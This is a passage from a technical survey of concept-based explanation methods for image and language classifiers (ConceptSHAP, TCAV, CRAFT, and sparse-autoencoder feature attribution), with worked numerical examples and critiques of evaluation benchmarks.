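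The same procedure works with LIME, which fits a linear model to inputs near the original. It also works with Anchors and LORE, which look for rules such as "if the wheels are present, the prediction stays the same". None of these methods needs access to the classifier's activations or gradients.

In checks of the generated inputs, concepts were present or absent as requested in 94.7% to 98.1% of cases, depending on the dataset. These checks don't show that everything else stayed the same. For text, the prompt asks for a new sentence that is similar to the original and contains the chosen concepts, so the wording can change in many other ways. If removing "praise for the acting" also makes a review shorter, Kernel SHAP attributes the effect of both changes to the praise.

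Liu and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked concepts and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. On average, it fell by 0.151 more with concept-level Kernel SHAP than with ordinary Kernel SHAP, and by 0.164 more with concept-level LIME than with ordinary LIME. For images, using concepts raised the average running time of Kernel SHAP from 2.1 to 12.5 seconds, with 1,000 generated inputs per explanation.

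### Accuracy, loss or one output?

ConceptSHAP divides accuracy over a dataset among concepts, while UnCLE's version of Kernel SHAP divides the output for one input, so they measure different things. A concept that is very important for recognizing a rare kind of zebra may add almost nothing to overall accuracy.

With an ideal g, an overall ConceptSHAP score can't be negative, because g can ignore any concept that doesn't help. So the scores don't show whether a concept raises or lowers a class's logit. In the film reviews, "awful" and "excellent" both have positive scores because both help g predict the label, though TCAV would distinguish between them.

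Accuracy also ignores confidence. If adding stripes raises the probability of "zebra" from 0.6 to 0.9, the prediction stays the same and stripes get no credit. A payoff based on the loss would count this change. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the average reduction in loss to compare two sources of information in a network, its concepts and a side channel that bypasses them. It treats all the concepts as a single player because it measures how much they contribute together.

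Completeness also depends on which labels are used to measure accuracy. Yeh and colleagues use the true labels, so g could correct some of the network's mistakes and push completeness above 1. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, use the network's own predictions instead. In their example of a model that decides on loans, whether an applicant later repays is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession affects the decision.

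### Credit for a concept the network ignores

Suppose a layer of a zebra detector encodes both stripes and hooves, but the upper half of the network uses only stripes. In the test pictures, stripes and hooves always occur together. If g receives only the hoof scores, it can learn to produce an activation with stripes whenever it detects hooves, and h will then output "zebra". Hooves alone therefore have a completeness of 1, as do stripes alone and both together, so ConceptSHAP gives each concept 1/2.

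A formula from Feng and colleagues shows why completeness can't distinguish the two. For one yes-or-no concept and two classes, the best g gives the network's most common prediction for pictures with the concept and its most common prediction for pictures without it. Suppose half the pictures have stripes, and the network predicts "zebra" for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The best g predicts "zebra" only for pictures with stripes, so it matches the network in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85% of cases. This accuracy depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together, and an analyst can compute it without training g or looking inside the network.

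Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV is closer to measuring whether it is necessary. They define both terms by frequencies, so a concept counts as sufficient if the prediction usually accompanies it, even if it doesn't cause the prediction.

Shapley values for ordinary features have the same problem, and the solution depends on how one fills in the missing features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two payoffs. The observational payoff averages the output over cases that share the known features, so the known features can provide information about the missing ones. The interventional payoff keeps the known features fixed and draws the missing ones independently of them.

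For the detector that uses only stripes, suppose half the pictures show both stripes and hooves and half show neither. The output is 1 with stripes and 0 without. For a picture with both, the payoffs and Shapley values are:

| Payoff | Nothing known | Stripes known | Hooves known | Both known | Value of stripes | Value of hooves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
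| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

ConceptSHAP behaves like the observational payoff, because g estimates missing concepts from the ones it is given. The interventional payoff correctly gives hooves zero, but computing it requires the network's output for hooves without stripes, a combination that never occurs in these pictures. An analyst has to edit the picture or the activation to get that output, which carries the same risks as leave-one-out.

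### How much can the learned map recover?

The map g can also recover information unrelated to the named concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out in a later review that even a random direction gives scores that help predict the label. In a layer with 512 neurons and a single position, 512 random directions almost always determine the activation exactly. With the raw dot products as scores, g could rebuild the activation perfectly and completeness would be at least 1, even though none of the directions is meaningful. A high completeness score is more convincing if the same number of random directions scores much lower.

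Scores for meaningful concepts can also carry extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes ways to measure how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, and how much extra information it carries about other concepts.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) distinguish completeness from fidelity in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Completeness concerns whether any new map could recover the network's outputs from the concepts. Fidelity concerns whether the network's original upper half gives the right outputs when a particular decoder rebuilds the activations. They prove that the completeness error is never larger than the fidelity error. If the slope of the upper half is bounded, the fidelity error is at most a constant times the error in the rebuilt activations.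 The reverse doesn't follow, so a g may recover the right labels through activations quite unlike the original ones.

Training g to reconstruct the activation would reduce this problem but wouldn't solve it for stripes and hooves. If the two always occur together, the most accurate reconstruction from hooves also includes stripes.

*PiCo* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2026) openly explains a second model rather than the original network. The researchers study networks that process satellite pictures and use seven physical concepts, such as leaf water content and forest canopy density. Simulated forests with known properties provide the concept vectors. The researchers reduce the network's output vector for each real picture to seven concept scores, then train a new classifier on these scores and compute Shapley values for that classifier. They chose Shapley values partly because TCAV needs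 a gradient, which some simple classifiers don't have.

The new classifiers kept between 70.0% and 93.8% of the accuracy possible with the full vector. The Shapley values describe how these classifiers use the seven concepts. She and colleagues note that one could instead keep the original classifier and use the concept scores only to interpret it, but the explanations would then be approximate.

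### Adding a concept can change the ranking

Suppose an analyst adds "black-and-white contrast" to the earlier list of stripes and hooves, and the contrast scores carry exactly the same information as the stripes scores. Contrast has a completeness of 0.6, whether alone or with stripes, and any set with hooves and at least one of the other two has 0.9.

Stripes now add 0.6 if they come first, which happens in a third of the orders. They add 0.4 if they come second after hooves, which happens in a sixth, and nothing if contrast has already joined. Their Shapley value is therefore 0.6/3 + 0.4/6, or about 0.27:

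| List of concepts | Stripes | Contrast | Hooves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and hooves | 0.50 | not included | 0.40 |
| Stripes, contrast and hooves | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Hooves now rank first, although neither the network nor the pictures have changed. With leave-one-out, stripes would fall from 0.4 to 0 and hooves would stay at 0.3. The Shapley value still gives stripes some credit, but two analysts with different concept lists can't directly compare their scores.

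Yeh and colleagues reduce this effect by removing one of any two concept vectors that point in almost the same direction (a dot product above 0.95). But two concepts can share information even if their vectors are perpendicular, as stripes and hooves may if they always appear in the same pictures. Treating related concepts as one player would avoid splitting their joint credit.

When Liu and colleagues added a correlated concept in a test on film reviews, the accuracy with which UnCLE's combined explanations predicted the classifier's behaviour fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.9%. But this accuracy can stay the same even when credit moves from one concept to another. For example, in a linear model with two identical concepts, weights of 0.5 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.25 and 0.25.

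## Can every feature-importance method be carried over to concepts?

Integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values each had to be adapted separately before they could score concepts. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues left open whether other feature-importance methods could be adapted too. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) gave a general method in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. If a short list of numbers records how much of each concept an activation contains, any feature-importance method can score those numbers as input features. But the concepts together must be enough to reconstruct the activation, and a handful of hand-picked concepts rarely is.

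### An activation as a sum of concepts

Fel and colleagues write an activation as a weighted sum of m concept vectors:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

They call the set of vectors a dictionary. The weights u₁ to uₘ are the activation's concept coordinates. For example, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation a = (2.6, 0.8) has coordinates 2 and 1. These coordinates can differ from the dot products used to measure a single concept in earlier sections. Here v₁ · a is 2.6 rather than 2, because v₂ points partly along v₁ and adds 0.6.

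The upper half of the network, h, then processes the rebuilt activation:

F(u) = h(u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)

F takes m numbers and returns a logit, so mathematically it is no different from a model that scores loan applications from m columns.

The plain gradient of F gives TCAV's sensitivity again. Raising uᵢ by ε moves the activation by εvᵢ, so by the chain rule

∂F/∂uᵢ = ∇h(a) · vᵢ

This is the conceptual sensitivity if vᵢ has length 1. If the sum only approximates the activation, the gradient is computed at the rebuilt activation instead of the original one.

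Several algorithms can learn a dictionary from a set of activations. K-means, which ACE uses, represents each activation by the nearest cluster centre, so one coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, and its coordinates can be negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the coordinates or the vectors, so concepts cannot cancel each other. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to compute the coordinates, most of which are zero.

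### Seven new concept scores

TCAV already used the gradient, and a method called CRAFT used Sobol indices, which the next part explains. Fel and colleagues derive seven more scores from existing feature-attribution methods:

| Method | Score for concept i |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | uᵢ × ∂F/∂uᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | uᵢ × the average slope on the way from 0 to u |
| SmoothGrad | the average slope after adding small random noise to the coordinates |
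| VarGrad | the variance of those noisy slopes |
| Occlusion | the drop in F when uᵢ becomes 0, which is leave-one-out |
| RISE | the average output when random masks shrink the other concepts but keep concept i whole |
| HSIC | the statistical dependence between the output and whether a random mask keeps concept i |

For a general baseline u⁰, the integrated gradients (IG) score is

IGᵢ = (uᵢ − u⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂uᵢ (u⁰ + t(u − u⁰)) dt

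This is the standard straight path, which the paper's appendix uses, but the formula in the main text has a misprint that gives a different path unless the baseline is zero. Fel and colleagues set the baseline to zero and approximate the integral with 30 points.

IG over coordinates has the sum property, but ICS, the earlier version of IG for concepts, generally does not. In the earlier example with the overlapping CAVs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the output rose by 2, but ICS gave each concept 1.96, for a total of 3.92. ICS double-counts the part that the two directions share. IG over coordinates avoids this by dividing the activation between them. Each concept then has a coordinate of 1/1.4 and an average slope of 1.4, so each scores 1 and the total is 2.

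The sum property applies to F(u) − F(0), the output for the rebuilt activation minus the output for an all-zero activation. A zero activation may be as unlike real data as a black image, so the usual doubts about baselines still apply.

### CRAFT and the Sobol index

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid the gradient, arguing that it gets noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

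CRAFT takes pictures that a network assigns to one class, including any it gets wrong, and cuts random crops from them. NMF then finds concepts in the crops' activations. One network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of people with shovels.

To score concepts, CRAFT multiplies each coordinate by its own random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the output Y. It repeats this for many sets of random numbers. The total Sobol index, a measure from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis, is

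Sᵢ = E[ variance of Y when only Mᵢ varies ] / total variance of Y

The numerator is how much Y varies with Mᵢ when the other random numbers are fixed, averaged over all their settings. A concept that doesn't affect the network's output has an index of 0.

The Sobol index can detect a concept that the gradient misses. For the zebra detector x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with both coordinates at 1, the gradient and leave-one-out give stripes and shape a score of 0. The random numbers also produce activations where one concept is nearly absent and the other affects the output, so each concept gets a Sobol index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction between the concepts.

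Squaring removes the sign, as in any variance. A concept that lowers the zebra logit by 3 has the same index as one that raises it by 3, so an analyst needs another score to tell whether a concept is evidence for or against a class.

### Three tests of a ranking

Fel and colleagues also adapt three tests from pixel attribution. All of them remove a concept by setting its coordinate to zero.

C-Deletion removes concepts one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the logit after each removal. The metric is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better because the logit fell earlier. C-Insertion starts with every coordinate at zero and restores the concepts in the same order. For C-Insertion, a larger area is better.

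C-μFidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws many random sets of concepts, all of the same size. For each set, it adds up the concepts' scores and measures how much the logit drops when those concepts are removed together. The result is the correlation between the summed scores and the drops across all the sets, where 1 is perfect.

These tests define importance as the effect of removal, which favours some methods. If each set in C-μFidelity has only one member, leave-one-out gets a perfect 1 on any network, because its importance scores and the measured drops are the same numbers. CRAFT's comparison has a similar bias. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. But the Sobol index is computed by shrinking coordinates towards zero, so it resembles the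 test much more closely than TCAV does.

### Why four methods are optimal in the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible result on all three tests in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. The reason is that the logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, h(a) = k · a + c. Substituting the sum of concepts gives

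F(u) = c + u₁s₁ + … + uₘsₘ, where sᵢ = k · vᵢ

Each concept adds uᵢsᵢ to the logit, whatever the other concepts do. The four methods then reduce to almost the same formula:

| Method | Score in the penultimate layer |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | uᵢsᵢ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | uᵢsᵢ, because the slope is the same along the whole path |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | uᵢsᵢ, because every other term cancels |
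| RISE | uᵢsᵢ/2 plus a constant that is the same for every concept |

Removing any set of concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. The lowest logit after n removals therefore comes from removing the n largest contributions. Going from the largest contribution to the smallest achieves this for every n at once, so no other order can give a smaller area in C-Deletion. The same argument in reverse covers C-Insertion. (Fel and colleagues prove it with matroids, structures from combinatorics for which always taking the best available item is optimal.)

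For C-μFidelity, the sum of the scores equals the drop in the logit, so the correlation is 1. With RISE, the sum is half the drop plus a constant for each member. All sets have the same number of members, so the constants don't affect the correlation.

### Why the plain gradient isn't one of them

Suppose the first concept has coordinate 8 and slope 0.5, the second has coordinate 1 and slope 3, and c is 0. Their contributions are 8 × 0.5 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the first concept contributes more to this logit. Ranking by gradient puts the second concept higher because its slope is six times as steep.

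The logit starts at 7. Removing the first concept lowers it to 3, while removing the second instead lowers it to 4. The area under the C-Deletion curve is 6.5 when concepts are removed in order of contribution and 7.5 when they are removed in order of gradient. With one concept per set, the gradient's C-μFidelity is −1, the worst possible, because the concept with the larger slope causes the smaller drop. A TCAV score based on sign counts couldn't rank the two concepts, because both slopes are positive for every picture.

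The ranking by gradient also depends on the lengths of the concept vectors. If v₁ were eight times as long, the first coordinate of the same activation would be 1 and its slope would be 4. The gradient would then rank the first concept higher, even though its contribution would still be 4. Setting every vector to length 1 makes the gradient well defined, but it still measures slope rather than contribution.

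SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient in this layer because noise in the coordinates doesn't change a constant slope. For the same reason, VarGrad gives every concept a score of 0. The Sobol index is proportional to the square of the contribution, so the two concepts get 0.64 and 0.36. This ranks them correctly, but a third concept with a contribution of −5 would rank above both, even though removing it would raise the logit.

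### How far the result reaches

The theorem doesn't help to choose among the four methods, because they contain the same information in the penultimate layer. It doesn't apply to earlier layers, where they disagree. But it explains why some researchers use the method that needs the least computation. In *ConSim*, for example, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) split several text classifiers at the penultimate layer and chose gradient times input because of this theorem.

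Fel and colleagues applied eight of the concept scores to successive blocks of ResNet50, an image classifier, and found that results on all three tests tended to improve closer to the output. They recommend finding concepts with NMF in the penultimate layer and scoring them with IG. According to the CRAFT paper, however, the last layers merge different concepts of the same class, so concepts may be harder to understand in the layer where their scores are easiest to verify. To divide an unclear concept into parts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and runs NMF on them again at an earlier layer.

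One clear advantage over TCAV is that each picture gets its own scores, in units of the logit. Fel and colleagues used these scores to find which concept contributed most each time a network labelled a picture "lemon". For 90% of the pictures, the main concept was the texture of the peel. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. In one mistake, the network labelled an orange a lemon because of its peel.

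### What a short list of concepts leaves out

An algorithm such as NMF chooses its vectors to rebuild activations. A person chooses "striped" and "hooves" out of interest in stripes and hooves, and there is no reason why the two should account for everything else in the layer. The exact equation needs a remainder r:

a = u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ + r

Even learned dictionaries can fail to reconstruct much of a layer's activations. In the last layer of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues report a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. On the data it was fitted to, PCA has the smallest possible squared error for a given number of directions, so an equal number of CAVs could not do better.

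An analyst can drop the remainder, hold it fixed while the concepts vary, or give it a coordinate and a score of its own. The choice can matter more than the choice of attribution method. Suppose stripes have a coordinate of 3, the remainder contributes 4, and the upper half of the network computes

ReLU(stripes + remainder − 5) = ReLU(3 + 4 − 5) = 2

IG with a zero baseline then gives:

| Treatment of the remainder | Output explained | Score for stripes | Score for the remainder |
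|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 0 | none |
| Held fixed | 2 | 2 | none |
| Scored like a concept | 2 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

Without the remainder, the total never reaches the threshold of 5, so the output is always 0 and no method can give stripes any credit. That explanation is correct for the rebuilt activation but wrong for the photograph. Holding the remainder fixed keeps the real logit, and the gradient is exactly TCAV's sensitivity. But the remainder becomes part of the baseline, so stripes get all the credit for what stripes and the remainder produced together. Scoring the remainder separately divides that credit between them and restores the sum property for the whole activation.

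In the penultimate layer, a concept's score is the same under all three treatments, but dropping the remainder can still mislead a reader. If stripes contribute 3 to the logit, hooves 1 and the remainder 8, someone who sees only the first two numbers would think stripes were three quarters of the evidence, when they are only a quarter. A large score for the remainder shows that the list of concepts is missing something important, but doesn't identify what is missing.

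### Coordinates for concepts that people choose

With human-defined concepts, the coordinates can be unstable. The usual way to find them is least squares, which makes the remainder as short as possible. If two concept vectors are nearly parallel, such as (1, 0) for stripes and (0.99, 0.14) for another concept, the activation (1, 0.5) gets coordinates of about −2.5 and 3.6, but a photograph can't contain a negative amount of stripes. Requiring coordinates of at least zero, as CRAFT does, changes them to 0 and about 1.06, but leaves a remainder of length 0.36. It also gives stripes no credit, although the activation is largely in their direction.

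A classifier's CAV may also be unsuitable as a dictionary vector. A dictionary's vectors have to add up to the activation, so each should point in the direction the activation moves when the concept is added. The pattern CAVs described earlier estimate that direction, so they are a better choice.

Yeh and colleagues describe an alternative for the penultimate layer that does use classifier directions. It rebuilds the network's weight vector for a class instead of the activation:

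k ≈ α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

Most of the weights αᵢ are zero and none is negative. Concept i contributes αᵢ × (vᵢ · a) to the logit, so the classifier direction vᵢ only has to measure the concept. This decomposition has a remainder too, since a list of labelled concepts rarely reproduces the weight vector exactly. Forbidding negative weights makes the decomposition easier to read, but it also means that no concept's weight can count as evidence against a class.

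### Sparse features in language models

Researchers now use the same construction to study language models, where the dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's encoder computes the coordinates and its decoder contains the vectors, so the direction used to measure a feature can differ from the direction used to add it. The features have no names at first, so people label them by looking at the texts in which they are active.

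In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model. They wrote each activation as a sum of features, a constant vector and an error term for the remainder. The error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and they scored it separately.

Their scores estimate how the output would change if one feature took the value it has in a different sentence. For example, the sentences might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

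estimated effect = gradient × (value in the other sentence − value in this one)

If the replacement value is zero, this method is gradient times input with the sign reversed. It scores every feature in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. The integrated gradients version averages the gradient at ten points between the original and replacement values, and takes longer because features in successive layers need separate calculations.

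Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of features in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders, points to the familiar problem of zero gradients.

Marks and colleagues checked the scores by keeping only the highest-scoring features and error terms and replacing everything else with its average. Fewer than 100 of them preserved most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, whereas preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. But removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted this ability, so error terms can have a large effect on the output even when they account for little of the variance.

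They also tried a practical use, training a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They used IG scores to pick out 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, removing those 55 raised accuracy for profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy for gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. The scores were good enough to find features worth inspecting, but a person made the final choice of which to remove.

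Marks and colleagues also used a similar approximation to score the links between features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces parts of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable approximation and draws a graph of how its features influence one another. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* makes such graphs by computing the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on the other features and the output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses attribution patching and IG on SAE features to look for signs that a model plans ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends using first-order scores only to shortlist features, then checking those features by changing them and rerunning the model.

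### When a small change switches features on and off

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a problem with attribution to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that doesn't arise with pixels. A small change in an earlier layer can replace one active feature with another, because many SAEs keep only the k features with the largest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. The SAEs that Li studied most closely keep 16 of 32,768 features.

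Suppose k is 1 and two features have encoder scores of 5 and 4.9. If a change upstream lowers the first score by 0.2, the second feature takes its place, and the coordinates go from (5, 0) to (0, 4.9). A gradient-based graph keeps the original list, so it predicts (4.8, 0).

Such switches are common. In five pairs of public SAEs, removing one feature changed the next layer's list in 74–89% of cases. When the list changed, the features that joined or left it accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in the coordinates. In SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, the coordinates change smoothly and the problem nearly disappears.

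Li adds the predicted change to every feature's encoder score and then chooses the top k again. For one pair of SAEs, this lowered the median relative error in the predicted coordinates from 0.739 to 0.121. When all 16 features were removed together, the correction had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary graph's 0.631. IG with the same correction had an error of at most 0.124, because it accounts for how the slope changes along the path. If only the new coordinates are needed, running the model again can be faster. On one graphics processor, rerunning it for 48 changes took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 with the correction.

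Better coordinates didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted coordinates into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced the effect on verb agreement of removing a feature. The mean error was 0.285 with the corrected coordinates and 0.146 with the uncorrected ones. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

Li's test produced this result because it kept the remainder at its old value. When one feature replaces another on the list, the rebuilt activation jumps but the model's real activation changes much less, so the remainder must change in the opposite direction to offset the jump. The test covers one task and one small model, but the arithmetic applies to any SAE of this kind. Holding the remainder fixed is reasonable when an analyst edits a coordinate directly, but not when the edit is in an earlier layer, because the remainder then changes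 along with the features.

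## Which concept scores agree with what a model is known to use?

To check a concept score, researchers need independent evidence of whether the model uses the concept. They have taken concepts out of pictures, rewritten texts, deleted coordinates inside networks, and tested whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's output. The same scores don't do best on every test.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

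Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and printed a caption at the bottom of the training pictures. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With 0% noise, the caption always named the class. With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead.

A network trained without noise could learn to recognise the objects, the captions or both. To find out which it relied on, the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant it relied on the objects, and low accuracy meant the captions. They then trained one CAV on pictures of the class and another on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

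The TCAV scores for the object followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, both were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise level. This makes sense because when captions are less reliable, accuracy during training depends more on recognizing the cucumber itself.

The result is encouraging, but accuracy without captions is only a rough measure of what a network uses. A network that recognises a cab from either the object or the word would classify every picture without a caption correctly. It would therefore appear to rely on the object, even though the word alone would have been enough. Pictures with the wrong caption would reveal this. The Visual-TCAV experiment used wrong letters in this way, and TCAV did poorly there.

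Near the output, TCAV and the accuracy test may also agree because, as explained earlier, the TCAV score there can depend only on whether the concept pictures have a higher average logit than the random ones. If the concept pictures are cabs without captions, this is almost the same as testing whether the network recognises them.

### What 50 people saw in saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to judge the networks from saliency maps. The study used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales and their confidence on a five-point scale.

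The maps correctly showed participants which concept was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In more than half of the conditions, participants' importance ratings for the object and the caption either did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong one. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not.

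The clearest case is the network trained with 100% noise, whose captions were all random and therefore no help in classifying the images. People who saw its saliency maps for cabs still did not notice that the object mattered more than the caption.

However, the comparison with TCAV is uneven. TCAV had a CAV for each of the two candidate concepts and returned a number for each. The maps had no information about the candidates, so participants had to add up bright pixels by eye. Because the captions were always at the bottom, the researchers could have summed the pixel scores inside and outside the caption area to get two numbers for the pixel methods as well, but they didn't report doing so.

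The participants also judged only the maps, not the TCAV scores, which the researchers compared directly with the networks' accuracy. The 52% therefore reflects errors in the maps and people's errors in reading them, while the TCAV result reflects only errors in the scores.

### A human test of TCAV that the paper doesn't report

In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues describe the same study differently. Citing Kim and colleagues, they write that users who saw TCAV scores were "almost always able to predict the correct model source". Kim and colleagues mention human experiments "to contrast with TCAV" in their introduction, but they describe only the test with saliency maps and give no participants, procedure or results for a human test of TCAV.

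The review also says that 52% of users identified the right model, but in the original, the maps conveyed the more important concept 52% of the time. The review says that one network depended on the text and the other on the object, but in the original, both networks relied more on the object when classifying cabs.

Been Kim co-wrote both texts, so the review may refer to an unpublished result, but it gives too little detail to check. The published experiment doesn't show that people understand a model better with TCAV. A test like the one in the review would also be very easy, because anyone who sees 0.9 for the object and 0.4 for the caption can say which is larger.

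### Changing one concept in a text

Changing a nurse's gender in an interview is harder than leaving a caption out of a picture, because other facts about the nurse may depend on gender. *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, handles this by generating its texts from an explicit causal model. Each concept gets its value from random noise and the concepts that influence it. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, with a template and an invented persona to add variety.

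To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and recalculate every concept that depends on it. They keep the noise, template and persona the same, and GPT-4o writes the text again at temperature zero to avoid adding randomness. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also changes the nurse's department from psychiatric care to intensive care. The concept's effect is the difference between the outputs of the model being explained for the two texts.

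The benchmark has three datasets. In one, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses. In another, it diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from patients' descriptions of their symptoms. In the third, it rates job applicants' personal statements. Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in them, but only 84.7% in the applicants' statements. Some measured effects for applicants may therefore be too small, because some statements don't express the intended concept value.

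The researchers rank the concepts by the size of their average effect on a model's output. They then count the share of concept pairs that an explanation method puts in the same order, which is 0.5 on average for a random ranking. One of the methods is ConceptSHAP with CAVs as its concept vectors. It has results only for the three fine-tuned models, so this table averages every method over those three:

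| Method | Nurses | Symptoms | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by fine-tuned embeddings | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LEACE | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Matching finds the three existing texts that are most similar to the original but have the new value of the concept, and compares the model's outputs for them with its output for the original. It can measure similarity with the embeddings of a language model trained on the same prediction task, or with the predicted values of the other concepts.

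ConceptSHAP's rankings had no clear relation to the measured effects. For one model on the nurse interviews, the largest effects came from gender, department and age, while ConceptSHAP ranked gender, race and seniority highest. Its averages are all below 0.5, but they don't show that it is worse than guessing. Scores for random rankings of seven concepts have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and all nine scores behind the averages are within two standard deviations of 0.5.

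The benchmark takes only the concept vectors from TCAV, so it doesn't test the TCAV score itself. The poor result could come from the vectors or from ConceptSHAP. In the symptom data, the disease causes all the symptoms, so each symptom carries information about the others. ConceptSHAP can then give credit to a symptom that the model hardly uses, as it did with the zebra's hooves.

### Who wrote the reference texts?

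Gat and colleagues had earlier found the opposite order on *CEBaB*, where counterfactuals from language models did better than matching. In CEBaB, people wrote the reference texts by editing restaurant reviews. *LIBERTy* argues that language models edit short texts much as people do, so their counterfactuals resemble CEBaB's references even if they don't reflect how the texts came about. This is plausible, but a similar objection applies to the new benchmark, because its matching methods choose from texts that came from the same causal model and GPT-4o prompts as the references. The reversal shows that the source of the reference texts affects the ranking, but it doesn't show which source is better.

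Some details also favour matching. The researchers generated the counterfactuals with a prompt that names which concepts to keep fixed and which may change. They call it the best of four prompts, but two of the others had better average scores in their own comparison on the applicant data. The strongest matching method takes its embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model trained to predict the same labels, and is most accurate when the explained model is also DeBERTa. The method's average error in estimating effects on single texts was 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o, where 0 is perfect.

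Counting pairs is also flawed because it gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. On the nurse interviews, Llama 3.1's average response to each of the seven concepts was between 0.208 and 0.227, so the order of the concepts is close to arbitrary. Matching by fine-tuned embeddings scored only 0.57 on these interviews.

### Deleting concepts from one fixed set

Two importance measures are easier to compare when both score the same concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with image classifiers that have a built-in sparse autoencoder. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, without the reconstruction error, so setting a concept's coordinate to zero removes that concept from the rest of the computation.

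The classifiers use B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and whose effective weights depend on the input. For concept coordinates u, each logit is exactly

logit = w₁(u)u₁ + … + wₘ(u)uₘ

The contribution of concept i is wᵢ(u)uᵢ, summed over all positions in the image. These contributions add up to the logit by design, but that alone doesn't make them right, because the same function can be written as such a sum in several ways. For example, u₁u₂ can be written as u₂ × u₁ + 0 × u₂, which gives all the credit to the first concept, or as ½u₂ × u₁ + ½u₁ × u₂, which divides the credit equally. Removing a concept can also change the weights of the others, so the logit may not fall by exactly that concept's contribution.

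The researchers checked the contributions with C-Deletion, which removes concepts in order of importance, using eight pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the overall accuracy faster than ordering them by the plain gradient or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. The researchers report curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

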